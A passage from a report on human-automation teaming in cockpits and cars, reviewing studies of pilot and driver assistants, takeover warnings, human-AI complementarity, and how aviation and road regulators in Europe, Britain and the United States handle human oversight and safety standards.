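European projects have built several other assistants, and their published results mostly cover pilots' opinions and workload. The EU-funded HAIKU project included assistants for replanning a route and for coping with startle, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's research website. A startle assistant described in *FOCUS* brightens and dims the cockpit lighting to pace the pilot's breathing and points out information the pilot may have missed.

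DLR, the German aerospace centre, has tested two ways to support a crew of one or two: a virtual co-pilot and a colleague on the ground (DLR, *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit*, 2025). DLR (2025) also announced a trial of AIR-DA, which helps pilots follow instructions from air traffic control. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that an AI co-pilot from the DARWIN project has flown in a real aircraft in simulated emergencies.

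| Assistant | Trial | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 5 pilots, A320 simulator | Pilots welcomed it |
| Virtual and remote co-pilots | 14 airline pilots, simulator | Positive feedback |
| AIR-DA | 21 commercial pilots, simulator | Researchers were still analysing workload, awareness and feedback |
| DARWIN co-pilot | Several test flights | Lower workload and better awareness |

In DLR's *DARWIN*, the project partners say the flights confirm that the system can safely support airliners with one pilot. Several flights can show that the equipment works and that pilots can use it, but not that one pilot with the system is as safe as two pilots.

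NASA's work has a similar limit. In 2018 Summer Brandt and colleagues had people follow airline flights from a ground station, with and without features meant to make the automation a better partner, such as explanations of its suggestions. Participants preferred the station with the features and said it reduced their workload. Pilots' opinions are useful because pilots may switch off or ignore an aid they dislike, but people can also like an aid that misleads them. In the diversion experiment, 17 of the 32 pilots said recommendations were helpful or asked for them.

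### Sharing the steering wheel

In a car with shared control, the driver keeps hold of the steering wheel while a motor gently turns it towards the path the computer has calculated as best. The driver can feel which way the computer is steering and can yield or push against it.

In 2012, Mark Mulder, David Abbink and Erwin Boer reported a study in which 42 people drove round curves in a simulator. With shared control, the car's largest deviation from its path was 11 percent smaller than when people drove unaided, and drivers made 16 percent fewer steering reversals. Full automation reduced the deviation by 35 percent, so the computer steered best alone when everything worked. The argument for shared control is that drivers who are still steering should be better prepared when the computer fails.

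Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested this in 2015 by switching the guidance off without warning. Each of their 32 participants drove a simulator unaided and with four kinds of steering guidance. Two kinds acted continuously, one more strongly than the other. The other two acted only once the car was half a metre from the centre of the lane. In this report's terms, the continuous kinds automated part of the task, and the other two were protective systems.

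All four designs prevented deviations of more than 0.7 metres. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and participants preferred its weaker version to the simpler of the two protective designs. But when the guidance stopped, drivers who had used continuous guidance briefly steered worse, while those who had used protective guidance did not. The protective designs were less precise, but this mattered little for safety because a car slightly off-centre is rarely dangerous. They were also less pleasant to use, which may matter more to buyers.

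### Bringing the driver back

At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds before an obstacle. With less time, drivers reacted sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Reaction speed is therefore a poor measure of how well a driver takes over, because a driver who reacts quickly may have acted before looking properly.

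In 2019, Bo Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a visual warning alone. They were slower if they had been holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were faster if they had already taken over before in the same experiment, so studies that repeat takeovers many times probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on a real road.

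More elaborate warnings don't always give drivers more information. In 2017, Petermeijer and colleagues gave 24 people takeover warnings from the left, the right or both sides, through loudspeakers and a vibrating seat. The drivers had to steer round a stationary car blocking their lane. They put their hands on the wheel sooner with sound and vibration together than with vibration alone, but they didn't change lane any sooner. Nearly everyone passed on the left whichever side the warning came from, and most hadn't noticed that it had a direction.

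A display can prepare the driver before any warning is necessary. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise an automated car in simulated snow. One group saw a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. On average, those drivers took over faster when they had to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less than the other group did, which was appropriate because the car would sometimes fail.

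The improvement depended on the car detecting when it was driving poorly. In the crashes that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's performance in poor visibility, the system warned drivers too late or not at all. Drivers of such a car might look away more if a display like Helldin's showed no problem.

Another design displays what the car detects, how it interprets the scene and what it predicts. According to *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such a display improved drivers' understanding and helped them adjust their reliance on the automation to the amount of traffic. A driver who sees that a cyclist is missing from the display has a reason to act before the car makes a mistake. But the driver must compare the display with the road, and looking at the display takes attention from the road.

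### Giving work back and rehearsing failures

In adaptive allocation, the division of work changes during the journey, usually so that the machine does more when the person is busy. Briefly returning a task to the person can also help. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers fly a simplified simulation while automation monitored the engine instruments. The volunteers missed most of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the instruments themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than volunteers who had not taken back the task.

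This result supports the pilots and locomotive engineers who want at least some manual operation. It suggests that manual practice may help people with monitoring as well as operating, and that fairly short periods could be enough. But the researchers followed the volunteers for only part of an experimental session, so the result doesn't show how often a pilot would need to repeat the practice.

Automation may leave a person worse off if it hands back a task at a bad moment. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues compared two rules for returning control to drivers. The automation switched off either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers' eyes wandered more and their steering was less stable when the switch-off depended on where they were looking. Under either rule, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

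An adaptive system also has to show the person which tasks it has just taken over or handed back. Unclear signals create the kind of mode confusion that pilots experienced on early A320s. A fixed schedule for dividing the tasks is less sophisticated but easier to follow.

Training can change how people use a system even when its design stays the same. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested the effect of letting people experience automation failures in training. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly. Some people still accepted a wrong diagnosis, so the training did not eliminate the problem.

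Even a short introduction may help drivers. In 2017, Sebastian Hergeth and colleagues gave 110 people different kinds of preparation for takeover requests, including a description and a practice run. Preparation helped more in the first takeover, which matters most to a new owner, than in a later one, presumably because everyone had some practice by then.

Pilots already rehearse failures in simulators, but they often know what is coming. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise the same control problems, half of them in a predictable order and half with unexpected variations. Those with the varied training did better in a later test that surprised them. In another study, published by EASA, 40 pilots received classroom and simulator training in a technique for managing startle. Those who applied it were more effective on key behaviours. Both kinds of training would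 have been relevant to the crew of Air France 447.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the large review that Wilson and colleagues cite. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive value means the combination did better.

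| Combination compared with | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly in their review.

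In the review, showing users the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference on average. This seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment, but the review combined very different displays and tasks, and its results varied enormously, so the average can hide designs that work. This is a reason to test each display rather than assume that transparency helps.

Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and systems working together with the better of the two working alone. That comparison suits a robotaxi company deciding whether to add a safety driver to a car that can already drive itself. For an airliner or a Level 2 car, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, because no system can yet do the whole job. The combination did much better than the person alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers are more likely to publish favourable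 results of this kind.

Most of the experiments asked people to choose an answer to a fixed question, such as whether a review was fake. A driver has to notice that a decision is needed and then act within seconds, perhaps after an hour with nothing to do. Average accuracy is also a poor measure where one rare mistake can kill hundreds of people. A human who slightly lowers an AI's average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent its worst errors.

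In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems in the review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out a loss. Emergency braking also divides the work in advance, and its record on the road is better evidence for this design than those experiments are.

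Newer work shows that help from an AI can make people worse at checking it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether a statement was true or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Unaided committees of three people were right on 62.5 percent of items, and the AI on 65.3 percent. The committees and the AI made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78 percent of the time.

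In one condition, the AI gave people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, falling to 61.7 percent, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on the items the AI got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. Since the AI was wrong on about 35 percent of items, the first change lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points (0.35 × 16.1) and the second raised it by about 4.8 points (0.65 × 7.3). Overall accuracy alone would therefore not show that the committees had become much worse as a check on the AI.

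On one set of items, when the AI's first choice was wrong and another of its answers was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. The researchers didn't compare matched groups in a controlled experiment, and nobody had to act quickly. Still, the result resembles what happened with the three airports and is a second reason to doubt that a list of options keeps people thinking independently.

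Shi and colleagues also measured how well the AI models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer, one model was more confident in the right answer 73 percent of the time and another 68 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A pilot using such an aid would often see high confidence in bad advice, so regulators would need to test the stated confidence as well as the advice.

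### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Even a striking result is imprecise when a group has only eight pilots. If one of the eight makes a mistake, the true share of pilots who would make it could be from 2 to 47 percent. If six do, the range is 41 to 93 percent. Zhang and colleagues had to pay each pilot 150 euros for a 90-minute session and still found recruitment hard. Students are easier to recruit, but they have no professional routines for an aid to disrupt or support.

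The people tested may also differ from those who would use the system. Of the 32 pilots in the diversion experiment, 30 were first officers, and all 32 worked alone. In an airliner, the other pilot might have pointed out that half the traffic for Hamburg was also heading for Hanover, so the mistake is stronger evidence of a risk on flights with one pilot than on flights with two.

Another weakness is that takeovers can be much more frequent in experiments than on the road. The drivers in Petermeijer's study of warnings had 18 in three sessions, while the owner of a good automated car might have one in several months. People in a simulator also expect something to happen, and their mistakes can't kill anyone. These conditions probably make them more alert but may also make them more willing to experiment with the system. Few studies last long enough to show whether people become complacent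 or learn to use the aid well.

Researchers also use the word "team" for very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 papers into five types of team, which differ in how much the members depend on each other and how long they work together. In one experiment, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a building. In another, two people and an AI took photographs from the air. Results from one type of team may not apply to another. Four other experimental papers they found on human-AI teams involved no AI.

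The largest gap in this research is that the experiments measure things such as workload and trust, while travellers care about safety. Lower workload may give a pilot time to plan or leave them bored. Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the system more than it deserved. Accidents are too rare to count in a simulator, but researchers could use normal service to count the events that lead to them.

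Unstable approaches would be a good first test. The Flight Safety Foundation has suggested a rate of 3.5 percent, which would give an airline with 100,000 flights a year about 3,500 of them. If the airline fitted an assistant like SafeTeam's to half its aircraft, and those crews went around from 10 percent of their unstable approaches while the others still did so from 3 percent, it would have about 175 go-arounds in one half of the fleet and 53 in the other after a year. That difference would be too large to be explained by chance. The airline would also have to check how well the go-arounds were flown, because a badly flown one can be more dangerous than the landing it replaced.

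## Do regulators require a human or a level of safety?

Most regulators require both a human and a level of safety, through different rules. Aviation authorities require airlines to carry two pilots and manufacturers to prove that aircraft systems are safe enough. For driverless cars, Britain and the United Nations have set a level of safety based on that of a good human driver. Two American bills would also have set safety requirements for driverless vehicles, but neither had become law by December 2026. For ordinary cars, governments require particular protective systems, such as emergency braking.

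### What each kind of rule rewards

A rule that requires a human removes the main commercial reason for replacing one. An airline has to pay two pilots however capable the automation is, so a manufacturer can't sell new automation by promising a smaller crew and has to offer something else, such as better safety or a lower workload. The required pilots are also there to deal with failures that engineers didn't predict. But the rule guarantees only that they are present, and they may be tired, bored or out of practice.

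A rule that requires a level of safety lets companies choose the design. A company that finds a cheaper way to reach that level keeps the savings, so it has a reason to look for one. It also has a reason to choose the measurement that makes its product look best, as Tesla's comparison of supervised cars with the American average shows.

When a regulator requires a device, inspectors can check that it is fitted and works. Every buyer gets the device, including those who would not have paid extra for it. But manufacturers may design for the official test rather than for the road, and the rule may stay in force after something better exists.

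American rules on airline crews require both a manageable workload and a minimum number of pilots. When the FAA certifies an airliner, it checks that the crew is large enough for the workload. A separate operating rule requires at least two pilots. If a manufacturer proved that one pilot could manage the workload, the aircraft would satisfy the certification rule, but airlines still couldn't fly it with only one pilot.

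Equipment rules can require a human in practice even when they don't mention one. American truckers have to place warning devices around a stopped truck. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) describes this as a de facto ban on trucks with nobody aboard. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that in autumn 2026 federal officials allowed driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, as the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association had feared.

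NHTSA is moving to remove similar obstacles for cars. In June it proposed dropping the brake pedal from highly automated vehicles (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In October it proposed dropping manual controls for lights and indicators in vehicles that only software can drive, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). A brake pedal adds no safety if nobody will press it. But drivers do more than operate controls, and regulators still have to decide who will take over their other tasks, such as helping passengers after a crash.

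### How aviation regulators approach AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to a person. In 2026 EASA described four levels to ICAO.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Collects and analyses information that feeds into no decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1, assistance | Helps to gather information, analyse it or decide | Decides |
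| 2, human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it |
| 3, advanced automation | Carries out the operation | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

An aid that compares diversion airports for a crew would be at EASA's Level 1. EASA's levels don't correspond to the SAE levels for cars. A car at SAE Level 3 needs a driver who is ready to take over, whereas an operation at EASA's Level 3 may have nobody supervising it.

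EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and set general standards for testing AI, for how people use it and for ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular parts of aviation. EASA expects the first proposal to "maintain the current level of safety", a lower aim than that of the pilots' federations, which want any change to the crew to improve safety.

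In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft concept paper for comment until 12 August. The previous edition (EASA, 2024) went no further than systems that make decisions under human oversight. The new one considers operations during which the person is elsewhere or not involved. The draft is guidance for possible future systems and doesn't change the requirement for two pilots. EASA still calls its approach "human-centric". Where nobody supervises the operation, the term can only describe how people design, approve and maintain the system.

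The FAA prefers to use its existing rules, which require a designer to show that any aircraft system does its job without creating an unacceptable hazard, and it expects them to work for AI too. The harder problem is showing that a neural network meets them. Engineers normally trace what each component must do back to what the aircraft must do, but they can't do this for a neural network, because its thousands of internal numbers come from training rather than from an engineer's specification. The FAA's 2024 roadmap suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the whole aircraft instead.

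The roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The FAA can assess a fixed version and then assess each update. The agency can't do that with a system that changes between flights, so it treats such systems as a research topic. It also wants to gain experience with small drones and experimental aircraft before airliners depend on AI.

The FAA advises people to treat AI as a tool and avoids the word "trust", while EASA writes about trustworthiness and teams. The difference is partly vocabulary, but it also affects who handles a problem. The FAA wants to treat difficulties between pilots and AI as ordinary human-factors problems unless the AI adds a new risk. AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) points out that the FAA also left ethics out of its roadmap, whereas EASA included it. In practice, ethics and safety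 overlap. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. It would treat this as a safety problem, and the designer would have to show that the monitor works for every pilot, including when it monitors a pilot flying alone.

The roadmap's other aim is to use AI to make flying safer. Software can search flight records for patterns that precede accidents. The latest standard for airborne collision avoidance already uses risk models developed with machine learning, in place of rules that engineers wrote for particular scenarios. AI has helped improve collision avoidance without taking over the pilot's job.

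The main FAA document since then, *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), sets out principles for automation in general. The FAA expects automation to reduce some risks, add others, and change what pilots do and how they qualify. Like the roadmap, the framework guides future decisions and imposes no new duty on airlines.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. A company that supplies a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The amount of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

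Under the Act, the people in charge should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. This is sensible but won't eliminate the bias, since even people who have practised with a faulty aid sometimes accept its mistakes.

Article 14 mostly does not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. The Act leaves them under their own safety laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it makes new rules under those laws. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the brief for its AI rules, cites the Act as the reason for developing them.

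Regulating through aviation and vehicle law makes sense because stopping a machine is not always safe. An office can switch off a program that sorts job applications and sort them by hand, but if a crew switches off the software that flies an aircraft, somebody has to fly it immediately. Under aviation law, EASA can write rules for that handover and decide what oversight means for an operation with no human supervisor.

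### The American safety case

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress for vehicles at Level 3 and above, would require manufacturers to write a safety case before selling an automated driving system. The safety case would have to argue that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" and explain where it can drive, how it responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it comes to a safe stop. The bill would not require a human driver, a steering wheel or a particular crash rate, but passengers in a driverless car would need a way to make it stop and let them out.

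Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and give them to NHTSA only on request. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that American carmakers already certify their own vehicles. But existing vehicle standards usually contain precise, measurable requirements, and the law requires them to be objective. The bill instead uses words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient". If NHTSA decided that a car had not responded appropriately to a cyclist, the manufacturer could reasonably disagree about what the word means.

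Precise tests would help, and NHTSA has begun to look for some. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes tests that should be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The government would first ask the public how to assess such vehicles, so the tests are unlikely to be ready soon.

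The bill's most useful part may be its requirement that manufacturers report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. Researchers could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. In exchange, states would lose the power to require their own crash reports or to ban a vehicle that has a safety case, though they would keep control of traffic laws, registration and insurance.

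A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026 (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). Waymo's industry association supported it and unions opposed it (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). It had gone no further by June. If it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

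### Trucks and taxis with a person on board

A separate road-funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would regulate automated trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Although their summary of the bill is titled *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, only a House committee had approved it, by 62 votes to 2 in May.

The bill would require a level of safety and, in some cases, a human. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven vehicle. A person would have to be on board if the truck carried dangerous goods that need warning placards, and a driver would have to sit at the wheel of any Level 3 truck. Remote drivers, and remote assistants who perform part of the driving, would need a commercial licence and have to work in the United States. Because monitoring a truck is also tiring, time spent doing it would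 count towards their legal driving hours.

A committee would also advise on how many trucks one remote worker may look after without making the roads less safe. The workload of Waymo's remote assistants shows why this is a better question than whether a human is involved.

The full House never voted on the bill. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expected Congress to extend the existing law and resume negotiations in 2027. Campaigners want to abandon the bill, partly because they think it would put untested vehicles on the road. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, says he won't start from scratch, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

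The states decide much of this themselves. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy automated trucks, but the governor vetoed both. Texas allows companies to run driverless vehicles commercially, but since May 2026 they have needed the state's authorisation. To get it, a company must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails.

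Washington, D.C., still requires a human in every automated car. *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (Fox 5 DC, 2026) reports that Waymo has tested there for two years and said in July that it had covered more than 300,000 miles, but it may test only with a safety driver behind the wheel. A bill would have allowed driverless tests and then a limited taxi service, with no more than 800 vehicles in the city. *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026) reports that the bill stalled in committee in November after a debate about jobs and safety.

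Requiring a safety driver makes sense while nobody knows how good a system is, but test miles with a driver on board can't fully show what would happen without one. In 2025 California published draft rules under which a heavy truck would have to complete 500,000 test miles with a person on board before driving alone. Even if it completed them without a crash, by the rule of three its crash rate could still be as high as 6 per million miles, four times the rate for human-driven trucks. Part of the credit for avoiding crashes would also belong to the person on board. A regulator would learn more by counting how often that person had to intervene and simulating what would have happened otherwise.

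### How good a driver must the machine match?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires more than the safety of an average driver. The government must write safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. It must also authorise each type of vehicle. When a car is driving itself, a company is responsible for how it drives.

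UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, applies a similar idea to individual situations. The car must avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. In one model, when a vehicle cuts in ahead, such a driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 42 metres in that time. The regulation also requires a human driver to be available to take over, and the car normally allows at least ten seconds for this before it starts to stop by itself.

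| | Safety required | Who checks it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SELF DRIVE Act, US** | No unreasonable risk | The manufacturer, with NHTSA able to request the evidence | Not passed |
| **BUILD America 250 Act, US** | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle | The manufacturer, using a federal standard still to be written | Not passed |
| **Automated Vehicles Act, Britain** | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | The government | Passed, with full use planned for late 2027 |
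| **UN Regulation 157** | Avoids collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid | National approval authorities | In force |

A UN working group approved a draft regulation for all automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it on for a June vote. It would require a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and continued monitoring on the road. UN vehicle regulations normally take effect about six months after a vote, so this one could not be in force by the end of 2026.

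Whether an automated vehicle passes a safety test may depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose that careful people drive 90 percent of all miles and crash once per million miles, while impaired or reckless people drive the rest and crash five times per million. The average is 1.4 crashes per million miles (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5). An automated vehicle that crashes 1.2 times per million miles would pass a test against the average but fail one against careful drivers.

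Crashes would fall by 14 percent if this vehicle replaced all kinds of driver equally, but rise by 20 percent if it replaced only careful ones. The second case matters most for trucks and taxis, where many of the drivers being replaced are experienced and sober. The British standard protects against that increase, but it could delay a vehicle that would reduce crashes overall. Compliance is also harder to measure, because careful drivers' mileage is unknown.

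### Compulsory protective systems

Since July 2024, European law has required every new car to have emergency braking for vehicles ahead, emergency lane keeping and a system that warns drivers who exceed the speed limit. In July 2026, the law added requirements for emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, and a warning for distracted drivers. Drivers can override the emergency systems. If they switch one off, it comes back on the next time they start the car, which should help with the problem of people leaving lane systems off.

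An American rule from 2024 requires carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking to all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. Most new cars already had some form of it, so the required performance matters most. A car must stop without touching the vehicle ahead from speeds of up to 62 mph, and must brake for pedestrians in daylight and in darkness, where existing systems were weakest. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, about 1 percent of American road deaths.

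The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, arguing that existing technology could not meet the 62 mph requirement in practice and that cars would brake before drivers expected it. The second objection has some merit, because at 62 mph a car has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, when an alert driver could still swerve. The rule includes two tests for false braking, but these can't reproduce every shadow or exit ramp that might trigger it. The similar rule for heavy trucks was still unfinished.

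Requiring a safety device works best when researchers have already measured its benefit, as they have for devices meant to prevent rear-end collisions. The case for requiring newer devices is weaker. NHTSA's October proposal on lighting would set standards for a cyan lamp that shows other people a vehicle is driving itself, but would let manufacturers omit it. The lamp could help police and fire crews, though one member of the public warned that drivers might cut in front of a car they knew would yield. Making the lamp optional would let researchers compare vehicles with and without it.

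### Who should check the result?

OOIDA and other critics of self-certification want the government to verify a safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. But government approval does not guarantee an independent check. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, it delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, and the approved design let one faulty sensor trigger MCAS. The agency had too few people to examine everything itself. NHTSA would have the same problem with driverless cars, whose makers may change the software many times a year.

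Regulators can also check results after vehicles go on sale, and for cars this can be fairly quick. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles. A new fleet that crashed twice as often would have about 40 crashes in its first 5 million miles, compared with 20 for human drivers. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so a regulator with reliable mileage data could act on it. But by then the fleet would already have caused about 20 extra crashes. An independent review before launch might prevent some of them, and limiting the size of a new fleet would make the rest happen more slowly.

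This method doesn't work for airliners, because their fatal accidents are too rare. That is the strongest argument for continuing to require two pilots. The requirement keeps a safeguard whose value nobody can measure precisely until there is good evidence for a replacement. It would become a poor rule if regulators refused to look at such evidence, or if they required a second pilot without ensuring that both pilots get the rest, training and manual flying practice they need to be useful.

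A rule requiring a human on board is harder to justify for a robotaxi with a long, independently checked safety record. If the law had required a supervisor in each of Waymo's cars, the company would probably have run far fewer of them, and people would have driven many of those miles at a higher crash rate. The same law would have been valuable at Cruise, whose car dragged a pedestrian because nobody was on board to keep it stopped. Regulators can tell two such companies apart only if both have to report their crashes and mileage.
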